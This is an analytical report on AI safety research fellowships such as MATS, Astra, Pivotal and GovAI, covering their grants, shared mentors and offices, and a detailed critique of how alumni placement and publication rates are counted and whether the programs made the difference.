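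In summer 2026, Pivotal fellows met a mentor and a research manager every week for nine weeks. Pivotal paid fellows £6,000 each, or £8,000 if they were senior, plus £2,000 towards housing for those from outside London. Tobias H, who posts Pivotal's announcements, wrote that about 70% of recent fellows had gone on to a funded extension. The next cohort starts on January 18, 2027 and lasts at least 15 weeks. If most fellows stay on anyway, a longer program means they don't need to win an extension halfway through a nine-week project. Pivotal also opened a separate nine-week biodefense fellowship in August 2026.

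Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the Astra fellowship, which began in the winter of 2023-24 with projects of two to three months. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists three months plus a three-month extension for the January 2026 cohort, and five months for the cohort that began in September 2026. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* sets the computing budget at up to $15,000 a month. Over five months, a fellow could receive $42,000 in stipend and use $75,000 of computing. Pivotal has offered £2,500 or more of computing for a nine-week fellowship, so its fellows have to choose much smaller experiments.

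Applicants to Astra's empirical stream go through an initial screening, a coding test with a reference check, work tests, and an interview. They need at least two references, and Constellation encourages them to include someone from its network. A reference from a colleague is easier to trust, so this is a sensible way to find good people quickly, but it also favors applicants who already know someone in the field. The lack of such contacts was one of the barriers MATS's organizers set out to remove in 2022.

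Astra's strategy and governance stream is partly a second fellowship for people who have already done one. In its call for the September 2026 cohort, Constellation listed MATS alumni among the junior candidates it wanted and ERA and Pivotal fellows among the mid-career ones. People with several years of full-time work in AI safety could apply for an "independent" route, with direct support from Constellation's staff instead of a mentor. Constellation says it recruits past fellows because employers tell it that candidates from established safety programs often lack the strategic thinking and initiative that full-time jobs demand. That may well be true, but Constellation names no employers, gives no numbers, and was advertising a program meant to teach those skills.

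GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, lets fellows on its main track choose their own topic, so judgment matters more in selection. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, which paid £12,000 for three months, lists the ability to prioritize between research directions among its criteria. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* combines the project with seminars and question sessions with experts. The newer *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for projects other than traditional research, which GovAI or a partner organization proposes. The UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, both supplied projects in summer 2026. This track may prepare people for policy jobs better than a research project would, because a paper is often the wrong product for someone who wants to work in government.

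CBAI resembles a small version of MATS with more room for governance. *Research Fellow (Spring 2026)* offered $8,000 for ten weeks, and *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* offered $10,000 for nine weeks, both with free housing for fellows from elsewhere. Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory differs more from MATS. It takes undergraduates and covers existential risks besides AI. Many of its students have presumably not chosen a career yet, so Bergal's argument for bringing new people into the field fits the laboratory better than it fits MATS.

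### What the grants pay for

Several of these programs belong to organizations that received general support or a grant for many activities, so their funding is harder to interpret than a grant for a fellowship alone.

PIBBSS received $1,686,290 in three grants for its summer fellowship. If the 2025 cohort had about 20 fellows, like the current one, it received about $84,000 per fellow, well above the $59,000 to $68,000 that the two-year grant provides per MATS fellow. A small program has fewer fellows to share the cost of staff, retreats and an office. CBAI received $350,000, which also supports workshops and seminars, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative 2025 Summer Fellowship*. That amount would pay for about ten fellows at the marginal cost MATS gave for that summer.

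Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* reproduces the Chicago grant notice, which describes two grants totaling $380,800 to the university and to BERI, the charity that held MATS's money for its first years. About $136,000 of that probably went to BERI. The laboratory got the money through Open Philanthropy's open call for capacity-building work.

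Pivotal received $395,608 for its 2024 summer program, according to Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)*, and then £686,000 in November 2024. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* gives the dollar value of the second award as $866,446 in its text and $836,507 in its heading. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in May 2025 and may have corrected only one of the two figures.

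LASR Labs has received one grant of its own, for £230,010, according to Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*. At the current stipend, that would pay 15 participants and leave almost nothing for staff. LASR Labs also shared in a grant of about $1.6 million to Arcadia Impact in October 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *Arcadia Impact — EA and AI Group Support in London*, that grant also paid for an office and student groups.

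Astra's funding is the hardest to separate out. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship* records $617,000 for participants, paid through the same nonprofit that handled MATS stipends. In June 2024, Constellation received two grants totaling $16,750,000. Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* lists research, workshops, residencies and fellowships among the uses but doesn't give an amount for each. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation General Support* records a further $3.2 million for the center as a whole.

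These records show general support for GovAI but no fellowship grant. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1,000,000 in May 2025 and $2,800,000 in June. Open Philanthropy also describes two general support grants totaling $2,995,207, which are probably the June award at a revised amount. If so, the total is about $4 million; counting them separately would give nearly $7 million. GovAI conducts research as well as training fellows, so only part of the money supports fellows.

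The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) received $1,647,005 in March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. LISA provides the office where LASR Labs and Pivotal run their programs, so the grant supports those fellowships indirectly. It also supports the research organizations in the same building.

The grants specifically for these fellowships add up to about $6.8 million. Counting all the mixed grants and general support as fellowship funding would bring the total to about $34 million, still below the roughly $43 million in published awards for MATS. The notices mention earlier awards to most of the same organizations, so neither total is complete.

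### Fellowships that AI companies run

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a safety fellowship with Constellation. OpenAI (2026) announced its program in April 2026 as a pilot for external researchers. The first cohort runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, nearly the same months as Astra's. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, either at Constellation's offices or remotely, and must produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

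OpenAI's priority topics include safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents, methods that protect privacy, ethics, and severe misuse. The list is open-ended, but it favors problems a company would like solved and omits how governments should regulate OpenAI or how outsiders could hold it to its promises. ERA's governance track explicitly covers accountability within AI companies, and Astra's strategy stream invites work on the danger that AI concentrates power in a few hands. Someone who wants to study those questions has good reason to choose a program that no AI company funds.

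OpenAI's program also offers a narrower choice of mentors, all of whom work for the company. Nonprofit programs use mentors from AI companies too (ERA, LASR Labs and Pivotal all list people from Google DeepMind), but they also have mentors from universities, government institutes and small nonprofits. OpenAI's mentors know a great deal about how developers train and test current models, which a nonprofit researcher may have to guess at. But fellows get credits for the API that OpenAI sells to customers and no access to internal systems, so they can't run experiments on the unreleased work their mentors see.

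A fellowship also lets the mentor's employer assess a possible recruit at length. Constellation expects many Astra fellows to join organizations that take part in the program, and one of its mentors, Aryan Bhatt, joined Redwood Research that way. OpenAI doesn't promise fellows jobs in its announcement, but those who hope for one have a reason to avoid conclusions that embarrass the company, even if no mentor asks them to. Fellows at nonprofits who want to join an AI company have the same reason, but that company isn't paying their stipend or supervising them during the fellowship.

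Company money helps by reducing the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving, but the reduction is smaller than it appears. The companies rely on Constellation for office space and help running the programs, and OpenAI's applicants send their questions to a Constellation email address. Open Philanthropy paid for much of what Constellation built.

### Shared mentors, offices and start dates

Astra and MATS have shared some senior mentors since Constellation opened applications for the first Astra cohort, when Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans were mentoring in both. A commenter who asked how to choose between the programs was told that most of the other mentors differed and that Astra fellows would work in Constellation's office, among the researchers there. Shlegeris and Evans are still listed as Astra mentors. Of Astra's eleven empirical mentors, five work at Redwood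 Research and three take part through the OpenAI and Anthropic fellowships.

Some fellows have since become mentors. Bhatt now supervises Astra fellows, as do Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Lifland and Dean were fellows in the first cohort, where they began work on the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress. People also move between programs. Alexandra Bates went from ERA to Constellation, and ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving and mentors in Astra.

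Brewer is one of many mentors from the funder. Coefficient Giving employs 13 of the 34 people on Astra's list of strategy and governance mentors. One is Max Nadeau, who also mentors in the MATS stream run by Coefficient Giving. Another is Asya Bergal, who is on the team that makes capacity-building grants. Unlike MATS, Astra has mentors from the team that pays for fellowships. Bergal and her colleagues probably learn more about Astra by mentoring in it than they could from grant reports, but they may also find it harder to judge a program they have spent months working in. Fellows who plan to start an organization also get to know the people most likely to fund it.

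LASR Labs and Pivotal share the LISA office in London with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and ARENA, a training program. Astra uses LISA as a second base for fellows in Britain. A LASR participant can have lunch with researchers from several possible employers, and one general support grant to LISA helps several programs.

These programs also compete for the same people at the same time of year. LASR Labs starts on January 11, 2027, ERA, GovAI and Pivotal on January 18, and MATS on January 19. An applicant with offers from several can accept only one, so the others will have given interviews and work tests to someone who declines. Tobias H notes that many AI safety programs accept between 1% and 5% of applicants. Those rates overstate how hard the field is to enter, because people often apply to several programs and each program counts them separately.

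## Where alumni work, and how they are counted

People who promote these fellowships usually claim that about four out of five alumni go on to work in AI safety. MATS has made several versions of this claim, and an outside count covering nine programs produced the same figure. But the counts cover different people and use different definitions of AI safety work, with some including a PhD or independent research on a grant.

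### The first alumni survey

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied (a 46% response rate), 78% were working on alignment. MATS published the results that October.

Only 49% of respondents, or 35 people, had a job or internship in alignment or control, and MATS did not report how many were interns. Another 29%, or 21 people, were doing alignment research independently, so the combined 78% isn't an employment rate. Independent researchers usually live on grants, but this group could include people working unpaid between job applications as well as people with a year's funding. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Asked what would help them, 39% said job recommendations and 46% said connections to research collaborators.

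The survey also touched on a common worry that these programs train people who then help make AI more powerful. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Of the five people first counted, two had not finished a program in the period the report covered, and two had replied in September 2024, after MATS closed the data. MATS said that alumni on safety teams at the big AI companies mostly chose the alignment category, and that a few chose both alignment and capabilities. The survey can't show how many alumni work at those companies.

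Since MATS, 39 respondents (54%) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If all 39 gave details, about 25 people, or 35% of respondents, had found a job this way. That share is lower than the 49% who had a job or internship, perhaps because some alumni returned to an earlier employer or were hired without formal interviews.

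### What the missing replies could change

If the 72 people who replied were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not reply. Of those who replied, 56 were working on alignment.

Suppose none of the other 85 were. Then the share for all alumni would be 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them were, it would be 141 out of 157, or 90%. In general:

share of all alumni = 0.46 × 78% + 0.54 × share among those who did not reply

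The first term is 36% regardless of what the missing people do. If half of them were working on alignment, the total would be 63%. For jobs and internships alone, the total could be anywhere from 22% to 76%.

Neither extreme is at all likely. The true figure was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, though some of the busiest researchers probably ignored the survey too. If the people who did not reply were half as likely to be working on alignment as those who did, the overall figure would be 57%.

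A higher response rate would have helped much more than a larger survey. If 80% of alumni had replied, and their answers had split the same way, the possible range would have been 62% to 82%.

### The extension fellows of 2024

MATS followed up more closely with the 36 people who did the fifth cohort's extension, which ended in July 2024. They were probably among the better placed of their cohort, since their mentors had endorsed them and they had won funding. About five months later, 18 of them answered a survey. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of the respondents were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work, and 17% had no job.

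The 61% is 11 of 18 people. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were taking PhDs and one was at a technical safety organization. These also add up to 11, so MATS evidently counted PhD students as working full-time on AI safety. That is reasonable if their research is on safety, but few of the 11 had what most people would call a job in the field.

Most of the fellows had hoped to join an existing safety organization. MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI) and did so. One person got a technical job at a frontier lab, but not in safety. MATS called the three without work a "partial failure" of its support for fellows leaving the program, and also blamed the shortage of safety jobs.

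Each of the 18 replies counts for more than five percentage points, so the figures are rough. But they show that many alumni were still unsettled at the end of 2024, even after six or seven months in the program.

### The 80% figure

In its autumn 2025 call for applicants, MATS claimed that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field. It said the 80% included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the policy research organization RAND, Redwood Research, METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do), Apollo Research and other organizations.

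MATS has not explained how it arrived at these numbers. The best clue is a reply under the 2024 report, where MATS wrote that it was researching where each alumnus had ended up, since that information was usually public. If the 80% comes from this research, missing survey replies are much less of a problem, because people who ignore a survey can still have public profiles. But someone at MATS had to decide which jobs counted, and MATS has not published a rule for that. It is unclear, for example, whether running a fellowship counts. The question applies to Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, who told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he was one of five participants in the pilot program.

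The numbers are also hard to reconcile. MATS had about 357 fellows through its seventh cohort, which had 77 fellows and finished in 2025. About 280 therefore finished before 2025, and 80% of them is about 224. If more than 200 of those 224 worked for established employers, at most about 24 were PhD students, independent researchers or founders of small start-ups. But independent researchers alone were 29% of respondents in the 2024 survey. Most likely the 200 includes some people who finished in 2025, or "and more" covers many universities and small organizations.

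If the 80% figure held for the first four cohorts, about 82% of the people who did not reply to the 2024 survey would have had to be in the field, slightly more than the share among those who did reply. That would be odd but is possible, because AI safety and security is a wider category than alignment and alumni had another year or more to find work. Kidd told Haimes that many people came to the Bay Area in the summer of 2022 but very few got jobs, because it was about two years too soon.

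MATS has repeated the claim in later announcements, but the group it covers varies. In the summer 2026 call that MATS posted on the EA Forum, the 80% applies to all alumni. In the version MATS sent to an academic mailing list for the same cohort, it applies only to people who finished before 2025. With 446 fellows to date, the first version would mean about 357 people working in AI safety and the second about 224. The mailing-list wording is probably correct, since MATS used it again in the call for autumn 2026.

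| MATS announcement | Fellows so far | Alumni the 80% covers |
|---|---|---|
| Call for winter 2026 | 450+ | Finished before 2025 |
| Call for summer 2026, EA Forum | 446 | All |
| Call for summer 2026, mailing list | 450+ | Finished before 2025 |
| Call for autumn 2026 | 500+ | Finished before 2025 |
| MATS Residency, August 2026 | 630+ | No figure |

The last row is from the announcement of the Residency, a new MATS program that will support experienced researchers for six to 24 months. MATS gave a higher total number of fellows there but no placement rate, so the 80% figure has had no real update in 2026 and now covers fewer than half of the people who have been through MATS.

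Leaving out recent fellows makes sense, because many are still on extensions or looking for work. But anyone who finished in early 2025 had more than a year to settle by August 2026, so MATS could have used a later cut-off. Including these fellows would be informative, because the cohorts have grown a lot and their members have had to compete with one another for jobs.

### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The response rate was around 27% if MATS contacted everyone who had taken part by then, about 455 people. MATS reports the results in its unsigned 2026 analysis of selection data and warns that respondents are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

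The analysis breaks down the results for 106 of them by cohort, with one column for people at an AI safety organization and another for people at a frontier lab. The rows add up to about 101 people (95%) in the first column and about 86 (81%) in the second, so at least 81 people must be in both. MATS does not define the columns, and safety teams at AI companies might reasonably belong in both, but that can't explain the whole overlap.

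All 18 respondents from the eighth cohort's extension, the most recent fellows, are in the frontier-lab column. They can't all have been working for companies like Anthropic, because the extension had barely begun when the survey closed and most of them were still doing research with MATS. The column may include people whose mentors worked at a frontier lab, or the analyst may have misread the answers. Whatever the cause, the column is not a reliable placement rate. The accompanying text says that 50% to 80% or more of respondents worked at a safety organization, but the table has between 83% and 100% for every cohort.

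The analyst also counted blank answers as "no", so someone who skipped the question about papers appears as unpublished. This lowers the figures, while the skew towards successful alumni raises them.

MATS also asked alumni how the program had helped them. The written summary says that connections and a stronger résumé dominated the answers and that fewer people named skills. The table has it the other way round:

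| How MATS helped | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The summary might still be right in a looser sense, since résumés, references and connections all help people get hired without making them better researchers, and together they were mentioned 75 times. But people could name more than one kind of help, so some of those mentions came from the same people. Skills also came ahead of credentials in 2024, when 49% of respondents said MATS had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize. The two surveys are fairly consistent on this, and the written summary differs from both.

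### Papers and blog posts

In the 2024 survey, 68% of the alumni who responded had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common kind of publication, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field discusses its work. Anyone can post there, so the 68% may include alumni whose work was never peer reviewed.

About 75% of the extension fellows who finished in July 2024 published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. The retrospective is inconsistent about how many had peer-reviewed work. It uses 57% in one place for the share of publishing fellows who had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of all the fellows, and in another for the share of the whole cohort who published a peer-reviewed paper.

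In the 2025 survey, about 64% of the 106 respondents had published something, and about a third had a paper at a top conference. However, a third of the respondents were from the eighth cohort and had hardly had time to publish. Without them, the shares rise to about 77% and 40%. These are the most useful publication figures available, but alumni who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and each of the other cohorts had only four to 20 respondents.

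MATS also publishes totals across the whole program, which rose from more than 115 papers with over 5,200 citations in autumn 2025 to more than 215 papers with over 17,000 citations by August 2026. That is about one paper for every three fellows. Several fellows often share a paper, so the proportion who have co-authored one could be much higher. Citations per paper rose from about 45 to about 79, partly because papers keep collecting citations for years.

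The citation totals are a weak measure of what fellows achieve, because many of their co-authors are well-known mentors whose papers attract readers anyway, and a few very popular papers could account for most of the total. In 2025 MATS also reported an h-index of 32, meaning 32 of its papers had at least 32 citations each. The h-index is somewhat more informative because one famous paper can't raise it by much.

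### LinkedIn profiles and repeat fellowships

The only count that covers several programs comes from an analyst who reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and PIBBSS. The other four are mainly in policy, journalism or research. About 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

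The analyst produced the 80% figure quickly. He extracted data with AI tools and judged by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition, and he treats the result as a rough indication. He estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. For MATS, he found 218 people out of about 446. People who have left the field may no longer mention a fellowship in it, which would raise the percentage. Some senior people may also leave it out because they don't want messages from recruiters.

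This count, made by an outsider with no stake in the answer, matches MATS's own, which is somewhat reassuring. But both probably relied on public profiles, and neither has a published definition of AI safety work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate surveys would have been.

The data on repeat fellowships are more reliable, because they depend only on whether a fellowship appears on a profile. The analyst found that 21.5% of people had attended another fellowship, 12.4% before the one being studied and 11.1% after it (some did both). Among ERA's alumni, 20.2% went on to another fellowship and 9.5% had attended one before. Among MATS's alumni, 6.9% went on to another and 15.1% had attended one before. So ERA seems to work partly as a route into other programs, while MATS tends to come near the end of a series of fellowships. Thirteen people had moved directly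 between GovAI and ERA, in either direction, and 13 between MATS and SPAR, which offers part-time remote mentoring.

These rates are probably too low, since people are less likely to list a short or less selective program. They also leave out people who repeat the same program. Kidd says an average of about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before.

Doing several fellowships can be reasonable if their purpose is to help people move into a new career, since some people will need three months and others six, just as students may do several internships before they graduate. But repeat fellowships complicate the placement figures, because a count taken on a given day may include people who are in AI safety only because another fellowship is paying them, often with money from the same funder. The MATS Residency could add to their number, since one of its tracks is open to MATS alumni who are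 temporarily unable to join a frontier lab. None of the published figures separates these people from those with permanent jobs.

The share of alumni working on AI capabilities is also uncertain. The analyst estimated in summer 2025 that 4.5% of the people in his data, around 30, were at frontier labs but not explicitly on safety teams. In a later comment, MATS put the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among its alumni at eight to one. If 80% work in safety, about 10% would work in capabilities, far more than the one person in 72 (1.4%) who reported doing so in 2024. The true share may be below 10%, because the ratio might count only people with jobs, not students or independent researchers. Still, 1.4% is probably too low for the program today.

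The other fellowships publish less. LASR Labs says in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it has published no report supporting the figure. Talos, a policy fellowship, gives 58 out of 83, or 70%, so readers can see how many people it counted. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows and names 27 of them with their employers. These employers include the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND and Apollo Research. ERA chose the 27 because they work on risks from advanced AI, so the list shows where a successful fellow might work but not how often fellows get such jobs. The list is also slightly out of date, since it places one alumna at GovAI although ERA says on the same page that she now works at Microsoft.

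### Organizations that alumni founded

MATS says that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni, or about 28 people, co-founded an active start-up. Lists by MATS and its alumni name nine organizations: Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Atla, Leap Labs, Theorem, Workshop Labs, Cadenza Labs (in the 2024 MATS survey) and Decode Research, whose co-founder was in the 2024 extension. If two or three alumni founded each one, these would account for most of the 28, so the 10% is plausible.

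Some of these are nonprofits and some are companies. Kidd told Haimes that Theorem and Atla went through Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups and advises them. He thinks alumni who start nonprofits benefit mainly from references, because the senior researchers who mentor fellows also advise the funders. These founders also finish their fellowships with research to show, which can win them a few months of initial funding.

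Apollo Research is the best-known case. According to Manifund, it launched in May 2023 with eight people and has grown to about 40. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Apollo started with about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund then added $335,000 through its regrantors, people to whom it gives a budget to make grants. Manifund estimates that Apollo raised around $20 million from investors in 2026.

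Timaeus studies how neural networks change as they learn. It started in 2023 with about $142,000 from Manifund's regrantors, and Timaeus lists Kidd and Hubinger, MATS's first mentor, among the people who led that grant. People from MATS therefore helped fund one of MATS's best-known successes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later that year. In 2025 it received grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). The $1.5 million grant is probably the $1,557,000 for operating expenses listed in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.

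In June 2026 Timaeus joined Resolution, a new nonprofit that aims to find more rigorous reasons for confidence that advanced AI will be safe. Manifund calls this a merger, but Resolution, which launched as Sequent, describes itself as a new organization started by researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Four of its seven founders came from Timaeus and three from the institute.

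Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Some of the base is for grants to other groups. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The base alone is about two and a half times the total Coefficient Giving has publicly awarded for MATS.

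By August 2026, MATS listed Resolution among the organizations its alumni had founded. At least one founder, Jesse Hoogland, is an alumnus, and he also co-founded Timaeus. But the listing gives MATS too much credit, because the research is led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the institute, who had a long career at OpenAI and DeepMind before that. Manifund, which was arguing that its own early grant to Timaeus had paid off enormously, conservatively credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's funding, or $32 million. Counting only the base, that share would be about $22 million.

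The grant is also not an independent endorsement of MATS's alumni, because Coefficient Giving paid for most of MATS, later became the main funder of Timaeus, and is Resolution's only initial funder. It knows these researchers well, which may make it a good judge of them, but the evidence would be stronger if other donors had also given Resolution large sums.

Resolution may do little to help the next fellows find jobs. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, but does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship. Resolution acknowledges that recruiting experienced researchers could reduce opportunities for people just starting out.

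## Whether the fellowships made the difference

By the usual count, about 80% of alumni work in AI safety, but many of them might have done so without a fellowship. MATS made offers to about 6% of its applicants for summer 2026. People who get through that selection can mostly program already, have done some research, and want to work in the field enough to apply.

If a program picked 100 people, 70 of whom would have ended up in AI safety anyway, it could truthfully advertise a 70% placement rate even if it had no effect on their careers. A program that raised the rate to 80% would advertise 80%, though it would have changed ten careers.

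No program has published a comparison that would show whether its fellowship made the difference. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programs, including MATS, Astra, ERA, LASR Labs and PIBBSS. None had compared its alumni with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programs.

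She counts MATS among the most transparent programs, but says its most significant finding may be that 30% of the alumni who answered its 2024 survey would have come without a stipend. People that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS's results may partly reflect how well it selects people. The inference is reasonable but can be pushed too far, because free housing in Berkeley and a good supervisor are valuable even without a stipend, and someone who would accept them unpaid might not have found them alone.

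A hire also adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. Fellows can't tell whether the employer would have, because they don't know who else applied.

### What fellows would have done instead

When the winter 2023-24 cohort arrived, MATS asked the fellows what they would most likely have done that winter without the program. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor, and 13% would have taken classes. Seven of the eight fellows who would have had a mentor were students.

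According to MATS's summary, fellows could give several answers when asked what they would have been doing that winter without the program, but according to the full text, they picked the one that fit best. If each fellow picked one, 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway. If they could pick several, the share is between 24% and 37%. Either way, most of the cohort would have been doing something else.

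This is some of the best direct evidence in the program's favor, but it covers a single winter. An engineer who would have stayed in a software job until spring might still have moved into AI safety a year later. The fellows were also guessing at what they would have done otherwise. One said they would probably have become a research engineer at an AI lab, but added that this might not have been realistic. Another would have gone to Astra, which has the same main funder, so MATS made little difference to that fellow, although the funder's money may still have made some.

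Without MATS, the largest group of fellows would have worked alone. They had already chosen the field, and the program gave them a supervisor, colleagues and an income.

### What alumni credit the program with

In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS asked those who had published whether the work would have existed without the program. It reports that 78% of respondents said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have. Only 68% of respondents had published anything, so the 78% must be a share of those who had, or about 38 of the 72 people who replied. Thomas-Walters objects that "possibly" and "probably" are very different answers, and MATS does not report them separately. Many of the 38 may have meant only that they couldn't rule out that the work depended on the program.

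Fewer alumni reported big gains in speed or quality. 10% said MATS brought publication forward by more than six months, 14% said it did so by one to six months, and 8% thought it made their work much better. Of the 39 alumni who got past a first job interview, 8% (about three people) said MATS had not contributed to their progress.

MATS also asked alumni about harm. One alumnus would probably not have gone into technical research without the program and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Another thought an ordinary engineering job would have taught them more engineering. A third found the experience slightly negative overall and lost some interest in the field, though they did not attribute this to MATS alone.

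The strongest claims come from founders. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, writes on his MATS page that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He explains that founders have to know and trust one another, and that at MATS he could get to know people and watch their research progress before anyone had to commit. His account is more convincing than a bare testimonial because it describes something a researcher working alone on a grant would have found hard to reproduce.

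Without MATS, Hobbhahn would very likely still be working on AI safety, but Apollo would very likely not exist. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving collected his account, along with others, for her essay. Someone gave him a book about superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015, and he took a master's degree and began a PhD to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 he was already doing safety research on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He also credits personal grants, people in the Bay Area who encouraged him, and the philanthropists who gave Apollo its starting capital.

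Other founders in the 2024 survey were less definite. A founder of Timaeus thought something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, probably more than a year later. A founder of Cadenza Labs thought the organization probably would not have existed in any form. MATS used Hobbhahn's statement, the most striking of them, to recruit for summer 2026.

Founders can also be wrong about their own history, and they have reasons to give too much credit to a program that helped them. But if even one organization of Apollo's size depended on MATS, that could matter more than a modest effect on all the other fellows. Placement rates don't capture this because they count Hobbhahn as one alumnus with a job.

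Ryan Kidd, a MATS alumnus, gave Bergal a ranked list of what had shaped his career, with his university's effective altruism group first. The MATS reading group came fifth and its research phase seventh, behind a book about existential risk and a workshop that flew him in from Australia. The mentor Neel Nanda entered the field through three back-to-back research internships. So some people get the same start without a fellowship, at least if someone is willing to take them on.

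### How the funder judges the program

Open Philanthropy's evidence comes mainly from asking people what had influenced them. In autumn 2020, it ran an invitation-only survey of about 200 people, most of them involved in or interested in work on the long-term future. The survey was meant to find out which programs had brought them in, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants.

The team repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people, and Bergal published part of the results. Each respondent listed, unprompted, the four most important influences on their career. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Six respondents (2%) listed MATS.

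The low figure for MATS isn't strong evidence against the program, since MATS had run only a few small cohorts and the answers mostly cover 2020 to 2022. For the same reason, the survey gives little support to a $23.6 million grant made in 2025. It does support Bergal's broader case that deliberate efforts can change careers, and its evidence is strongest for efforts that first introduce people to the subject.

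Bergal warns that her team found respondents partly through the organizations it funds, and that people may have named those organizations because the survey came from the organizations' funder. The team also surveyed only people who were doing relevant work or seemed likely to, which left out people who attended the same programs but went into something else. The results can therefore show which programs successful people remember, but not how often a program succeeds.

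She also says she has no rigorous way to compare capacity building with direct research. When she split her time between the two kinds of grantmaking in 2021, she judged the capacity-building team to be several times more effective, perhaps ten times, and moved to it full-time. She thinks the gap has since narrowed because the opportunities in technical research have improved. Her intuitions deserve some weight because she has seen hundreds of applications, but outsiders can't check them.

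Better evidence may exist. Replying to Thomas-Walters, Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving has internally investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never shared the results. He thinks its grantmakers may judge impact better than an outside evaluator, because the value of alignment research is hard to assess without technical knowledge. He may be right, but the grantmakers who investigate MATS have already recommended tens of millions of dollars for it, and publishing even a summary would let others see how much they think MATS adds and why. Kidd would welcome an independent "GiveWell for AI safety", though he would have a conflict of interest in funding one.

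Coefficient Giving has published no cost-effectiveness estimate for MATS, but the calculation is short once someone supplies the missing number:

cost per additional person = cost per fellow ÷ share of fellows for whom the program made the difference

If a fellowship costs about $60,000 and raises a fellow's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points, each extra person in the field costs $300,000. The cost is $600,000 if the effect is 10 points and $1.2 million if it is 5. Paying $300,000 is cheap if the person stays for ten years and does good work, but $1.2 million is expensive unless a few fellows turn out to be exceptional.

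Kidd would calculate the cost differently, since MATS aims mainly to speed people up. If every fellow started six months sooner, $60,000 would buy half a year of research, so a full year would cost $120,000. That is a reasonable price for a skilled researcher, but assuming six months for everyone is generous, because few alumni reported being sped up that much.

He adds that the best applicants would presumably take a better option if they had one. That shows MATS was the most attractive choice open to them that season, but their next-best option could have been almost as good.

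### Comparing offers with the waitlist

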